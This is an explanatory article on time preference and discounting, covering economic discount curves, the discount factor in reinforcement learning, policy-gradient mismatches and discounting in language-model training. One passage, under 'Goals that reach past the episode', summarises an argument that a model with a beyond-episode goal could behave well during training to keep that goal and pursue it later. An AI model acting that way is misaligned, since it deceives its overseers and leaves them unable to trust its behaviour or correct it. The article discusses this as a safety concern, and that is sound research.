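# Time preferences and discounting in trained AI systems

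## What is a time preference, and where does time enter the training of an AI system?

Time preference is how much more or less an agent values an outcome depending on when it occurs. For example, a person's choice between $100 now and $150 in a year gives some evidence of how much a year's delay matters to them. Economists study such decisions under the name intertemporal choice, and psychologists study them under the name delay discounting. Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, often gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Whether that weighting affects how the trained system chooses between present and future outcomes is a separate question.

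If a person chooses $100 today over $150 in a year, we learn that they value the later $150 at less than $100 today, but not how much less. To measure this, an experimenter keeps the $100 fixed and raises the later amount until the person chooses to wait. *Time Preference* (Cheung, 2024) describes this design, called a choice list, as standard in economics. The later amount at which the two options are equally attractive is the indifference point. For someone whose indifference point is $150, a dollar in a year is worth about 67 cents today.

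That inference assumes that $150 is worth one and a half times as much to the person as $100. Cheung gives the example of someone who prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow. The second apple may add less value than the first, so an experimenter who attributes the whole choice to impatience will overstate how impatient the person is. Economists disagree about how much this matters. Some estimate the correction from people's choices about risk, which lowers the estimated discount rates a lot. Others estimate it from choices over time and find that almost no correction is needed.

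### Discount functions

A discount function gives the weight for every delay, whereas an indifference point gives it for only one. Most work in this field uses one of three discount functions.

Under exponential discounting, a reward's value falls by the same proportion with each period of delay, so a reward t periods away has weight δ^t, with δ between 0 and 1. Paul Samuelson proposed the model in 1937, though he thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave that way (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*). Economists adopted it largely because it was simple and its formula resembled the one for compound interest.

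In hyperbolic discounting, a reward's value falls quickly at first as the delay grows, then more slowly. The usual formula is 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay and k is the discount rate, usually per day. A higher k makes the curve steeper.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives successive periods the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Each period of delay multiplies a reward's weight by δ, and any reward that isn't immediate is also multiplied once by β. This extra reduction, with β below 1, represents present bias. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, took the form from a model of altruism between generations and applied it to how one person treats their own later selves.

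The three curves can agree about one delay and disagree about the rest. The parameters in this table all make 100 dollars in a year worth 67 dollars today:

| Discounting | Weight after t days | 100 dollars in 30 days | In 1 year | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | δ^t, δ = 0.99889 | 97 | 67 | 2 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + kt), k = 0.00137 | 96 | 67 | 17 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | βδ^t, β = 0.8, δ = 0.9995 | 79 | 67 | 13 |

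Finding the shape of a discount curve requires testing several delays. In 1981 Richard Thaler asked people what later sum would be as good as $15 now. The median answers, which Frederick and colleagues report, were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. These answers imply annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent, whereas an exponential discounter would have the same rate at every delay. The usual explanation is hyperbolic discounting. Another possible explanation comes from Daniel Read, who found that people discount an interval more when it is divided into parts. In his experiment, the rate was roughly the same for three successive eight-month intervals, which hyperbolic discounting does not predict.

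The shape matters because, of the three, only exponential discounting keeps preferences steady as time passes. For example, an agent with a steep hyperbolic curve (k = 0.2 per day) might face a choice between $100 on one day and $110 on the next.

- Thirty days ahead, the $100 is worth 100/(1 + 0.2 × 30) = 14.29 and the $110 is worth 110/(1 + 0.2 × 31) = 15.28. The chooser plans to wait.
- Five days ahead, both are worth exactly 50.
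- On the day, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 110/1.2 = 91.67. The chooser takes the $100.

Only the date has changed. An exponential discounter with a single rate compares 100 with 110δ however far off the rewards are, so the preference never flips. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* points out that exponential curves can produce a flip if the smaller reward is discounted at a steeper rate than the larger one, but this requires two rates, while a hyperbolic curve needs only one. A quasi-hyperbolic chooser flips when the smaller reward becomes available immediately. With the values Laibson uses for illustration, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, and days as periods, the $110 counts for 108.9 against 100 while both dates lie ahead, and for 65.3 against 100 once the smaller sum is available immediately.

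So impatience and inconsistency are different properties. Cheung stresses that an exponential discounter can be extremely short-sighted and still never give in to temptation, because it always does what it planned to do.

### How reinforcement learning weights the future

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the loop: at each step the agent observes a state, takes an action, and receives a new state and a reward, which is just a number. The rule that takes the agent from states to actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards to come:

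G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. This is exponential discounting with γ in place of δ. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

Some of the reasons for discounting are technical and don't depend on how much later rewards matter. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, introduces discounting because an endless sum of rewards may be infinite, and a system cannot maximize an infinite sum. Bista adds that when rewards are bounded, a γ below 1 guarantees that certain standard algorithms converge.

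A common value for the discount factor is γ = 0.99. A reward 100 steps away then has weight 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the weight of an immediate reward. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, the same as 100 undiscounted rewards of 1. As a rule of thumb, the effective horizon, the distance over which rewards still count noticeably, is therefore roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps.

Discount weights fall off gradually, with no sharp cutoff at the horizon. At γ = 0.99, about 37% of the total weight lies beyond the hundredth step. Leike defines the effective horizon more strictly, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a small share ε of the weight. At γ = 0.99, that is about 300 steps for ε = 5% and about 460 for ε = 1%. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses the same kind of definition and gives it a practical meaning: if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the return is scaled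 to the same range, ignoring everything past the horizon changes the return by at most ε.

The designer chooses how long each step lasts. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) calculates an effective horizon of 100 trading days for daily rebalancing at γ = 0.99, and of 20 weeks for weekly rebalancing at γ = 0.95. With five trading days to the week, the two horizons are the same length. Engineers sometimes do the calculation in reverse. For a controller of a rotating detonation engine, *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) first fixes the span of physical time that should count, then sets γ to 1 minus the step length divided by that span. Steps of 10 time units and a span of 100 give γ = 0.9. Steps of 1 would give γ = 0.99 for the same span.

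The discount factor and the episode length together set the training horizon, which is how far ahead consequences affect the training signal. An episode is the stretch of interaction over which training adds up the reward that reinforces an action. With γ = 1 and episodes of ten steps, nothing after the tenth step counts. With γ = 0.9 and episodes of a thousand steps, the effective horizon is also about ten steps, but the weight on later rewards fades gradually.

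Finding where an episode ends can take some care. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the "intuitive episode", a natural-looking unit such as a game of chess or a conversation with a chatbot, from the "incentivized episode", the span whose consequences training pressures the system to take into account. A designer can choose the intuitive episode, but the incentivized episode depends on the details of the training algorithm. The only easy limit on its length is the length of training. If a training run lasts six months, consequences that take longer than six months to appear cannot have influenced it.

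### Four things that are easily confused

Bista writes that the discount factor controls how much the agent "cares" about future rewards. This is ordinary textbook language and does no harm in a textbook. For the question of what a trained system will do, it runs together four things:

1. the discount factor, which the designer sets
2. the discounting that the system's choices imply
3. the system's ability to plan far ahead
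4. the system's belief about how likely the future is to arrive

An example in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an agent's discount factor can differ from the discounting its choices seem to imply. The agent chooses between two branches. The left gives an immediate reward of 10. The right gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, so its return is 50γ − 50γ². At γ = 0.5 the right branch is worth 12.5, and the best policy takes it. At both γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 it is worth only 4.5, and the best policy takes the 10. At γ = 0.1 this is because the 50 hardly counts, and at γ = 0.9 it is because the loss counts nearly in full. An observer who saw only that the agent took the immediate reward might call it impatient in both cases, but would be wrong at γ = 0.9.

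We also cannot tell from γ whether the trained policy has a time preference of its own. During training, γ affects which actions are reinforced. In a new situation, the resulting policy might weigh sooner against later in its own way, or it might just repeat whatever training reinforced, without weighing anything.

The ability to plan is also separate from time preference. The same paper calls what γ sets the "effective planning horizon", but at the fork, finding the best policy requires searching the whole right branch whatever γ is. The discount factor changes how much the −50 counts, but not the ability to foresee it. A chess program may search twenty moves deep for an objective that ends with the game. Another system could give great weight to the next decade and still be very bad at forecasting the next week.

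Beliefs about the future can lead to the same choices as impatience. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including uncertainty, and reserve "time preference" for simply wanting the benefit sooner. In 1834 the economist John Rae observed that "sailors and soldiers are prodigals" and attributed this to the dangers of their work. Someone who takes the $100 now because the payer may be gone in a year may have no time preference at all, which is why, as Cheung explains, experimenters try to make early and late payments equally credible. Uncertainty and time preference can also give a reward the same numerical weight. If every step has a 1% chance of being the last, a reward 100 steps away has a 37% chance of arriving, which equals its weight under a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

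### How a language model is made, and how it counts time

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers usually train one in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network over a very large body of text to make the token that actually came next more probable. Instruction tuning works in much the same way but uses example requests and good replies, so that the model learns to answer a question rather than just continue it. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, some procedure scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Bista dates the rise of scores based on human feedback to 2022. Reasoning training, which came later, teaches a model to write out long reasoning before it answers. The reward often depends on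 a check of the result, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests.

Pretraining and instruction tuning usually involve no reward, and so no discount factor γ, but their horizon is longer than the single token that the model predicts. Carlsmith notes that in a transformer, the network design behind most language models, training can favour computations at one position that help predict later tokens.

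These stages measure time in tokens or conversation turns, while people measure it in days and years. The engineers of the detonation engine could convert steps into ordinary time because each step had a known length. A token has no such length, so no formula converts a discount factor per token into a discount rate per day. A thousand tokens may take a few seconds to produce and may describe an afternoon or a century. When someone asks a model to choose between $100 now and $150 in a year, the model relies on a meaning of "a year" that it learned from text by people who had time preferences of their own.

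### Goals that reach past the episode

The main safety worry is that a system may come to aim at outcomes beyond the training horizon, even though training can respond only to outcomes within it. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model might learn exactly that goal, or it might learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. The second is a beyond-episode goal, meaning a goal about outcomes after the training episode ends. Both goals could earn the same reward. But if a system with the beyond-episode goal understood that it was in training, it could have a reason to behave well for now, so that it could keep the goal intact and pursue it later. Its good behaviour would then be poor evidence of what it would do after training. Researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce such a goal.

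## What does the discount factor do when an agent is trained by reinforcement learning?

The discount factor γ helps determine which policy earns the highest discounted return, so changing γ may change which policy is best even if the environment's rewards stay the same. Designers also lower γ to stop an agent from relying on poor predictions about the distant future. Most popular algorithms apply γ in a way that does not match the discounted return they supposedly maximize.

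### How γ changes the best policy

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that chooses between two branches. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives a reward of 200 after a delay, so that reward is weighted by γ⁴.

| γ | Value of left branch | Value of right branch | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.32 | left |
| 0.4 | 10 | 5.12 | left |
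| 0.5 | 10 | 12.50 | right |
| 0.9 | 10 | 131.22 | right |

The paper puts the switch at γ = 0.5, but solving 200γ⁴ = 10 gives about 0.47. Below that threshold, the best policy never collects the 200, although the agent could easily reach it, and training that works perfectly will produce that policy.

In the fork described earlier, where a loss of 50 follows the delayed gain, the later branch has the higher discounted return only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, so a higher γ does not always favour waiting.

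The same researchers trained agents in three grid worlds with ten values of γ, including γ = 1, and scored them on total undiscounted reward. γ = 1 was not the best value in any of the three, even though the score ignored delay. When the agent had to collect 40 scattered items, effective horizons of 16 and 32 steps worked best. When it had to reach a jackpot before a time limit and then collect smaller rewards, the best horizon was 128 steps.

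### Why a lower γ can work better

One reason is error in what the agent has learned. Suppose an agent estimates from experience where each action leads, then uses this model to plan. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) explains that errors in the model accumulate along the planned path, so a shorter plan accumulates less error.

It helps to distinguish two discount factors. The evaluation discount factor, γₑ, is part of the measure of the agent's performance. The algorithm uses the planning discount factor, γ, to find a policy, and γ can be lower than γₑ. On Atari games, a standard test, researchers typically score agents with γₑ = 1 but train them with a smaller γ.

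Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, proved a bound on how much an agent can lose by planning with an imperfect model. In their setting, the agent knows the rewards but has to estimate where actions lead, from n samples of each action in each state. It then follows whichever policy is best in the estimated world at discount factor γ. The loss is the gap between this policy's return and the best possible return, both measured in the real world with γₑ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

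loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n]

Here R is the largest possible reward, S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, given the rewards, if actions could lead anywhere.

The expression before the plus sign is the cost of looking less far ahead, which the agent would pay even with a perfect model. It equals R times the difference between the effective horizons 1/(1 − γₑ) and 1/(1 − γ), so it disappears when γ = γₑ. The expression after the plus sign is the cost of errors in the model, which rises steeply with γ. For γₑ = 0.99, the numbers are:

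| γ | Cost of looking less far ahead | Multiplier on the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98R | 8R |
| 0.9 | 90R | 200R |
| 0.95 | 80R | 800R |
| 0.99 | 0 | 20,000R |

Quadrupling the number of samples halves the loss from model errors but doesn't change the loss from looking less far ahead. The γ that minimizes the total loss therefore rises towards γₑ as data accumulates.

N also grows with γ. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, so, barring ties, only one policy can be optimal. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal when γ is close enough to 1. Choosing among more policies with the same data makes it more likely that the chosen policy looks good only because of errors in the model. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting. But N is inside a logarithm in the bound, so most of the bound's increase comes from the factor 1/(1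 − γ)².

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction in 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, with γₑ = 0.99. They gave the planner between 5 and 50 runs of experience, each ten steps long. The loss was lowest at intermediate values of γ. In almost all the environments, the best γ rose with the amount of data, but even with 50 runs its average was far below 0.99.

The bound predicts the direction of this effect much better than its size. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues calculated the bound for the same kind of environment in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018). An intermediate γ gave the lowest bound only when n was between about 50,000 and 900,000. With fewer samples the bound was lowest at γ = 0, and with more, at γ = γₑ. But when they repeated the experiment, intermediate values of γ gave the lowest actual losses with only 5 to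 50 short runs.

Limiting the number of steps in a plan involves the same trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) describes an agent that learns a model of simulated bodies and uses it to plan their movements. The best plan length was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks tested. Plans of 20 steps did worse than the default of 6 on three of the tasks, by 9% to 86%.

Agents that learn without a model can benefit from a lower γ too. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers temporal-difference learning, in which an agent updates its estimate of one state's value using its estimate for the next. For some versions of this method, lowering γ is mathematically equivalent to activation regularization, a technique for reducing overfitting in neural networks.

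A designer may set γ = 0.9 only to guard against error, without wanting an impatient agent. The agent still learns from returns in which distant rewards count for very little.

### The missing weight in policy updates

Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters directly, making actions more likely when they lead to high returns. In the actor-critic version, the policy is the actor, and a second learned function, the critic, estimates the return that will follow from each state. In theory, discounting enters the update for an action at step t in two places:

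1. The critic estimates the return that follows the action, discounting from step t.
2. The algorithm multiplies the result by γᵗ. The objective is the return from the start of the episode, and from there everything after step t is worth only γᵗ as much.

In symbols, the direction that increases the discounted return fastest is the average over episodes of

Σ γᵗ Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ∇ log π(Aₜ | Sₜ)

where Q is the discounted return expected after taking action Aₜ in state Sₜ, π is the policy's probability of taking that action, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action more likely.

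Common implementations skip the multiplication by γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, an action at step 500 should have less than 1% of the weight of the first action, but these implementations give both the same weight. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight leave out γᵗ, and only one of the papers that introduced these algorithms mentions the omission. The omission is still common. For instance, the example code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes returns with γ = 0.99 and then weights every step equally.

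Without γᵗ, the update does not follow the gradient of the discounted return from the start of the episode, and because the critic still discounts, it does not follow the gradient of the undiscounted total either. Nota and Thomas proved that the update may not be the gradient of any function. In their example, an agent makes two decisions in a row and gets a reward of 1 only if both are right. The reward arrives one step after the first decision, so it has weight γ in the update to that decision and weight 1 in the update to the second. Unless γ = 1, no function has these two updates as its gradient. With γᵗ included, the reward would have weight γ in both updates.

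They also constructed a case in which the omission leads to the worst possible policy. The agent has a single parameter, so it must choose between actions a and b with the same probabilities in every state. Always choosing a gives rewards of 1, −2 and 100, while always choosing b gives −1, 2 and −100. Action a is better whether we count only the first reward or all three. With γ = 0, the correct update uses only the first step and makes a more likely. The usual update also includes the second step, which shifts the policy towards b twice as strongly, so the agent learns to always choose b.

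This proof covers the simplest form of the update. Several of the eight algorithms reuse old data or add other terms, and the proof does not show what those versions optimize.

Algorithms that omit γᵗ nevertheless work well in practice. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, investigated why, using simulated robots and PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm. They first scored agents on undiscounted reward, as most practitioners do, and tried five discount factors for the critic, from 0.95 to 1. The best was always below 1, partly because a lower γ makes the critic's training targets less noisy. Further tests suggested that a lower γ also helps the network learn useful internal features. On this view, practitioners want to maximize total undiscounted reward, and they use γ to make training easier. *On the Convergence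 of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) likewise treats the usual update as a biased approximation of the undiscounted objective.

Zhang and colleagues then scored agents on the discounted return, which should favour the version with γᵗ. They ran 12 tests, each pairing one of two robots with a particular discount factor, and the usual version did better in 8. To find out why, they built a third version that used late steps to train the network's shared layers but gave those steps little direct influence on the choice of actions. In those 8 tests, the third version always beat the version with γᵗ, and it roughly matched the usual version in 5. Late steps therefore seem to have helped mainly by improving the network's features.

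Another set of tests reversed the sign of every reward after the point where γᵗ fell below 0.05, about step 300 for γ = 0.99. Rewards that late hardly affect the discounted return from the start. Standard PPO still learned from them at full weight, and it did much worse than the corrected version in 10 of the 12 tests.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, identified conditions under which the usual update still reaches the best discounted return. The policy must be a table with separate parameters for each state, every state must be a possible starting point, the updates must be free of sampling noise, and the way the environment moves between states must meet some technical conditions. In a table, the weight on a state affects how quickly the policy improves there, but not which action is best. A neural network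 uses the same parameters for many states, so a change that improves one decision can make another worse, and the weights influence which decision the update favors. This causes the failure in Nota and Thomas's example, where the policy has a single parameter.

For one common type of table, Wang and colleagues also worked out which update is faster in the long run. They calculate each state's share of visits under the best policy, first with later visits discounted and then without discounting, and divide the first share by the second. The usual update is faster if these ratios average less than 1 and slower if they average more. If two states have 60% and 40% of undiscounted visits, and 80% and 20% of discounted ones, the average is (0.8/0.6 + 0.2/0.4)/2 ≈ 0.92, so the usual update eventually leaves about 8% less error than the correct one.

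The guarantees are weaker for neural networks and other general policies. The gap between the usual and correct update directions shrinks at least as fast as 1 − γ as γ approaches 1. Under some smoothness assumptions, the usual update keeps reaching policies that the correct update would change little, but these policies may not be the best ones.

### Training with other discount curves

Most deep reinforcement learning methods use one fixed discount factor, as *AdaGamma* (2026) notes, so they discount exponentially, and each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 per step, delaying a reward from step 0 to step 1 halves its weight, while delaying it from step 9 to step 10 reduces it by only an eleventh.

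Researchers can train an agent to discount hyperbolically by combining several exponential discount curves. In 2019, William Fedus and colleagues trained a network to estimate values for several discount factors at once, then combined the estimates in a weighted sum that approximates hyperbolic discounting. An agent that is unsure how likely each step is to be its last ends up with a similar mixture. At each step, Fedus's agent chose the action with the highest combined value, measuring delays from that step.

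Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, argue that this is inconsistent, using the example of a choice between $1 at one step and $1.10 at the next. With k = 1, an agent offered this choice at step 0 values the $1 at 1 and the $1.10 at 0.55, so it takes the $1. If the choice comes at step 365 instead, the $1.10 is worth slightly more than the $1 when valued from the start of the episode, so the best plan is to wait. But an agent that treats every step as the first will take the $1 when it reaches step 365.

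Moghimi and colleagues trained agents that keep track of time and always discount from the start of the episode. Such an agent takes the $1 at step 0 and waits for the $1.10 at step 365. It is following the plan that looked best at the start, although the researchers call this a preference reversal. A policy that depends only on the current state, with no record of time, cannot do this because it has to respond the same way whenever it gets the same offer.

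They then tested agents on an investment problem with two goals, one available halfway through and the other at the end. When both goals were equally valuable, agents bought one as soon as they could afford it, whichever way they discounted. When the late goal was worth twice as much, hyperbolic agents bought the early goal much more often than exponential ones. The difference was smaller for risk-averse agents, which tended to buy a goal at the first opportunity anyway. The researchers interpret the result as preference reversal, but an exponential agent with a lower γ might also favour the early goal, so this comparison alone is better evidence of impatience than of reversal. Showing a reversal requires moving both goals further into the future and finding that the same agent changes its choice.

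An agent's attitude to risk can determine whether switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting makes it choose a nearer or a farther target. In a small grid world with six possible targets, the researchers calculated the best plan under exponential discounting with γ = 0.8 and under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. Switching to the hyperbolic curve moved a risk-neutral agent from the second-nearest target to the nearest. It moved a mildly risk-averse agent from the third to the fifth, and a more risk-averse one from the fourth to the sixth. The hyperbolic curve falls faster at first but more slowly later, so it favours both a gamble close by and a safer reward far away.

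Keeping to one plan also improved performance. On 50 Atari games, Moghimi and colleagues compared their method with the older one, which treats every step as the first. Both used hyperbolic discounting. Their method scored higher in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. It still did considerably better when the older method was also given the time, so access to the time does not explain the gain.

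### Inferring behaviour from the discount factor

The discount factor limits what training could have reinforced. At γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away has to be about 38,000 times as large as an immediate one to count equally. If an agent trained at that setting regularly gives up immediate rewards for modest ones 100 steps later, discounted return probably does not explain this behavior. The usual update omits γᵗ, so the limit applies from each step onward, and training reinforces looking about as far ahead late in a long episode as at the beginning.

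Within that limit, very different discount factors can produce the same behaviour. Khetarpal and colleagues cite David Blackwell's classic 1962 result that every finite environment has a threshold for γ above which the same policy remains optimal. In the jackpot fork the threshold is about 0.47, so perfectly trained agents with γ = 0.6 and γ = 0.999 would act identically. An observer could infer from their choices at the fork only that γ was above 0.47.

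How patient an agent looks depends on the speed of its environment as well as on γ. Jiang and colleagues proved that slowing an environment down has the same effect on the ranking of policies as lowering γ. For example, suppose each action has a 10 in 11 chance of leaving the agent where it is. The best policy in this slowed-down world at γ = 0.99 is the same as the best policy in the original world at γ = 0.9.

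Predicting an agent's choices therefore requires knowing the rewards and their timing, how quickly the environment changes, how accurate the agent's estimates are, and which update the algorithm actually uses. Even that may not be enough in a new environment. All the experiments above scored agents on the tasks they were trained on, so they did not measure how an agent trained with a particular γ would weigh sooner rewards against later ones in other tasks.

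## What kind of discounting are language models trained with?

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses no discounting. Developers set the discount factor γ to 1 and give a single reward at the end of the reply, so a correct answer gets the same reward whether it took 200 tokens or 20,000. Some researchers set γ below 1, but they count delay in tokens or conversation turns, so the model learns to use fewer of them. Neither approach directly rewards a model for preferring money this week to money next year. If a model has such a preference, it probably comes from something else in its training.

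### One reward at the end

For a language model, the usual episode is one reply. Each token is an action, and the episode ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches a length limit. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, surveyed these methods and found that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1. Usually every reward is zero except the last one, R_T, which might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The return from step t is then

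Gₜ = γ^(T − t − 1) R_T

With γ = 1, the return is R_T at every point in the reply. With γ below 1, the return at the start is γ^(T − 1) R_T, which shrinks as the reply gets longer.

The usual technical reason for discounting is to keep the sum of rewards finite, but a reply has a limited length, so its rewards can't add up to infinity anyway. There is also a good reason not to discount, because it often becomes clear only at the end whether a reply is correct (Li, Tsu and colleagues, 2026, *Fibration Policy Optimization*). At γ = 0.99 per token, a final reward of 1 for a correct 1,000-token solution would give the first token a return of about 0.00004, so training would hardly reinforce a good beginning.

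Setting γ = 1 has a theoretical drawback. A classic result guarantees that a policy will improve if each update stays below a certain size, which depends on γ. Li and colleagues prove that this size is zero when γ = 1, so developers have to choose a limit another way.

One popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has no obvious place for a discount factor. It samples several replies to the same prompt and scores each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If two of four replies are correct, the average reward is 0.5, and every token in both correct replies gets the same positive score. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers often extend GRPO to tasks with many turns by treating the whole interaction as a single action. This fixes the discount factor γ at 1 and removes the incentive to solve the problem quickly.

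Even without discounting (γ = 1), training can still favour short or long replies. PPO, the actor-critic algorithm described earlier, has another parameter, λ, which controls how far each update relies on the critic's estimates instead of the rewards that followed. Developers often use λ = 0.95 with γ = 1. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when λ is below 1, PPO favours shorter replies if the reward is positive and longer ones if it is negative.

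Developers also control reply length through the reward. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, a method that gives no reward to any reply over a token limit and gradually lowers that limit. A correct answer gets full weight up to the limit and none beyond it, a pattern that doesn't match any of the usual discount curves. Other methods subtract more reward the further a reply exceeds the limit, or train the model to keep to a length budget stated in the prompt.

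### What happens when γ is below 1

Liu and colleagues tested several discount factors by training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the game reports whether the hidden number is higher or lower. The best strategy is to always guess the middle of the remaining range (binary search).

Here γ applied to each turn, not each token. With lower values of γ, the model learned to finish in fewer turns, approaching the researchers' stated optimum of log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6, the number of halvings needed to reduce 50 numbers to one. But a guess can be right before the range has shrunk to one number, so perfect binary search averages about 4.9 guesses and never needs more than six.

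At γ = 0.9, winning on turn 6 is worth 0.59 and winning on turn 10 is worth 0.39. At γ = 0.999, the values are 0.995 and 0.991, so there is almost no reward for speed. In one game at γ = 0.999, the trained model used all ten of its guesses, and the last repeated a number it had already tried. In another game at γ = 0.9, it guessed 25, 12, 18, 21 and 23, which left only 22.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure at γ = 0.999 to this missing incentive. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that runs out of guesses loses the reward at any γ. The lower γ probably also made it easier for the model to learn which guesses were useful.

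At least one company has used this kind of discounting in a released product. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) is a web research agent that takes 23 reasoning steps per task on average. In training, step i of a correct attempt with T steps earned the final reward multiplied by γ^(T − i). When two correct attempts had the same final reward, the opening steps of the shorter one earned more.

A reward for speed can conflict with accuracy. At γ = 0.95 per turn, success on turn 10 is worth 0.95⁹ = 0.63 at the start, and success on turn 20 is worth 0.95¹⁹ = 0.38. A ten-turn method that works 60% of the time is therefore worth about as much as a twenty-turn method that always works. If the faster method works 70% of the time, training favours it over the one that always works.

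Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this conflict disappears. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful replies take L steps on average, then for γ close to 1 its discounted return is approximately

p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

As γ approaches 1, the effect of length becomes too small to outweigh any difference in accuracy, so length matters only between equally accurate policies. The researchers proved that Blackwell's threshold for γ also exists for any finite set of policies. Above the threshold, the best policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful replies. The threshold depends on the task and the available policies, so a γ that is high enough for one task may be too low for another.

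Ayoub and colleagues applied discounting only to the reasoning tokens and only to the reward for correctness. On several sets of mathematics problems, replies became much shorter while accuracy matched that of undiscounted training. Even a fairly low γ may not hurt performance when solutions are short. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with γ = 0.98 and with γ = 1. On school-level word problems, it scored 88.1% with discounting and 87.1% without.

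Discounting can also change how a model reasons within a reply. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that lowering γ for the correctness reward made a model switch between approaches more often, quickly giving up on those that did not seem to lead immediately to a correct answer. This looks like impatience, with the delay measured in text rather than time. The paper also reports that a low γ worked well for a repetition penalty, which falls close to the tokens at fault.

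### The length tax

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, measured what discounting costs on longer tasks. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent does chores for a user, and trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. A series of automatic checks determines whether the agent has completed a task. The researchers rewarded completion, and also rewarded each turn that increased the share of checks passed. They then tested the agents on 168 new tasks:

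| Model size (parameters) | Tasks completed, γ = 1 | Tasks completed, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 71.5% | 68.5% |
| 9 billion | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| 35 billion | 78.7% | 65.1% |

These are averages over three training runs. The discounted runs varied a lot, so the 3-point gap for the smallest model is weak evidence. The gaps of about 10 and 13.5 points for the larger models are more convincing, especially since a second algorithm, GiGPO, also did about 6 and 17 points worse with discounting at those sizes.

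Ma and colleagues call the cause a "length tax". If an agent adds a turn that leaves its progress unchanged, every later reward arrives one turn later and, at γ = 0.95, contributes 5% less to the credit for each earlier turn. The reduction is the same whether the agent wasted the turn or used it to look up something it needed.

The researchers examined groups of attempts at the same task in which every attempt succeeded. At γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of groups. When they recalculated credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, the shortest attempt ranked highest in only 5% to 16% of groups.

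The agents learned to take fewer turns, and the losses were largest on tasks that needed many. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Task difficulty | Average turns, γ = 1 | Average turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Discounting helps in the guessing game because the fastest strategy is also the most reliable, but in AppWorld it discourages some of the steps that a difficult task requires.

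### Why shorter replies do not imply impatience about money

Discounting by token or turn depends on how many steps come before the reward, not on the dates that a reply mentions. Suppose a user asks whether to spend a bonus now or put it into a pension, and a model writes two 300-token replies, one recommending each option. If a grader gives both replies the same score, they have the same discounted return at any γ, even though the pension pays out decades later.

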